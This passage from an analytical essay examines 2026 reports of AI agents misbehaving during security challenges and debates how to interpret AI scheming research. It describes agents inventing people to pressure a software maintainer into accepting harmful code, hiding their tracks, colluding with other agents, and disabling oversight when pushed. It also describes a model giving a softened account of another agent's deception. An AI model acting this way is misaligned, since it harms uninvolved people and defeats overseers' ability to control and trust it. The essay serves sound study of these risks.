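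Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing would go wrong would have been right more than 99.99% of the time but would have missed all six. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge forecasts of dangerous plans because such plans are rare.

### Inventing people

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a security challenge by seven models. This time the institute gave the agents internet access on purpose, to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

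In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

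A fraud investigator would recognize every step of this. We might have predicted most of it by asking what a con artist would do, but nobody at the institute had a reason to ask that. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Employers make a similar assumption when they write contracts that don't explicitly forbid employees from inventing colleagues to win an argument.

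AISI says the agents did all this to complete the challenge. Some prompts were faulty and led an agent to believe no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. An honest person who believed it was all a game might act the same way as a dishonest person who didn't, so this uncertainty matters a great deal for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere.

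Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models made 44 runs between them with no recorded misbehavior. These are small numbers from one challenge, but they point to a limitation of predicting a model's plan by picturing a person. That method gives the same forecast for all seven models, whereas someone who knew each model's record could have made different and probably better forecasts.

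### Were the goals recognisable?

Carlsmith observed in 2025 that misbehaving models had mostly pursued goals people can recognise, which he allowed might include power or survival for its own sake. The incidents of 2026 are harder cases for this observation, but most seem to have involved more ordinary goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the agents in AISI's challenge were trying to solve it. Anthropic reports no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", but it was judging its own models and was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published.

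The agents' loyalty to their peers is the hardest case to judge by asking what a person would do. People do feel solidarity, but they seldom give up their own chances for strangers they have just met. Most of these peers, however, were copies of the same model. We don't know how a person would treat many copies of themselves, so we can't use human experience to judge whether the loyalty was strange.

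Carlsmith's claim is also rather easy to fit to events after the fact, because we can find a human motive for almost anything. In each of these incidents, people had set a difficult task with a clear measure of success, so we could always explain the model's behavior by saying "it wanted to finish the task". A very strange goal would be more likely to show in what a model does when it has time and resources to spare. To test the claim properly, someone would have to say beforehand which goals would count as strange.

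Even if Carlsmith is right about the goals, people may not foresee the plans. AISI's staff knew what the agents were trying to achieve, because they had set the challenge, but they still did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe. Passing an exam is a very human goal, yet in pursuing it the agents attacked a company that had no part in setting the exam.

### Washoe and the water bird

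A year before these incidents, researchers at the same UK institute warned against reading too much into such stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language with research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want.

The most famous of the apes was a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been inventing a phrase for an animal she had no sign for, or she may have been signing "water" and "bird" separately because she saw both. The people who raised her like a child preferred the first explanation, which was more exciting. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's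 signs without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs long and mostly repeated a demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that credits the system with too much thought. They distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, adding that "nothing else matters", and some models disabled oversight to do so. This shows that the models can behave that way when pushed, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do otherwise. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming. They note that models could have learned it from the many human schemes in their training data, and they want better evidence because the danger may be real.

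The warning also applies to the reports on the 2026 incidents. METR could not read all the records, many of which ran to millions of word fragments, so it left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it downplayed a plainly deceptive act on the grounds that other agents had approved it. METR warns that the results may make the agents seem better-intentioned and better organised than they were. Even words like "volunteered" and "apologised" may be too strong. Press coverage can add to the problem, as when Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* had "a heap of deception" in its headline. AISI had written of "potentially deceptive" behaviour, although it also used "deception" without qualification elsewhere in its report.

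One can reply that the 2026 evidence is better than a story about a swan, because METR and AISI counted both the agents that behaved in a given way and those that did not. No researcher told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to invent people, and the targets were real. On Dennett's view, we may also talk about an agent's goals without claiming to know its inner life, as long as doing so leads to correct predictions.

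This answers the complaint about anecdotes fairly well, but not the complaint about controls. Anthropic itself says that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison of its models. A faulty prompt is also a little like a trainer's unconscious cue if it leaves an agent thinking it can succeed only by breaking the rules. Dennett's defence works only if somebody makes the predictions first, but these motives were all assigned afterwards. A better experiment would give the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of a task inside a properly sealed network. Before it began, some forecasters would write down what a person would do, and others would write down what competently pursuing the score would require.
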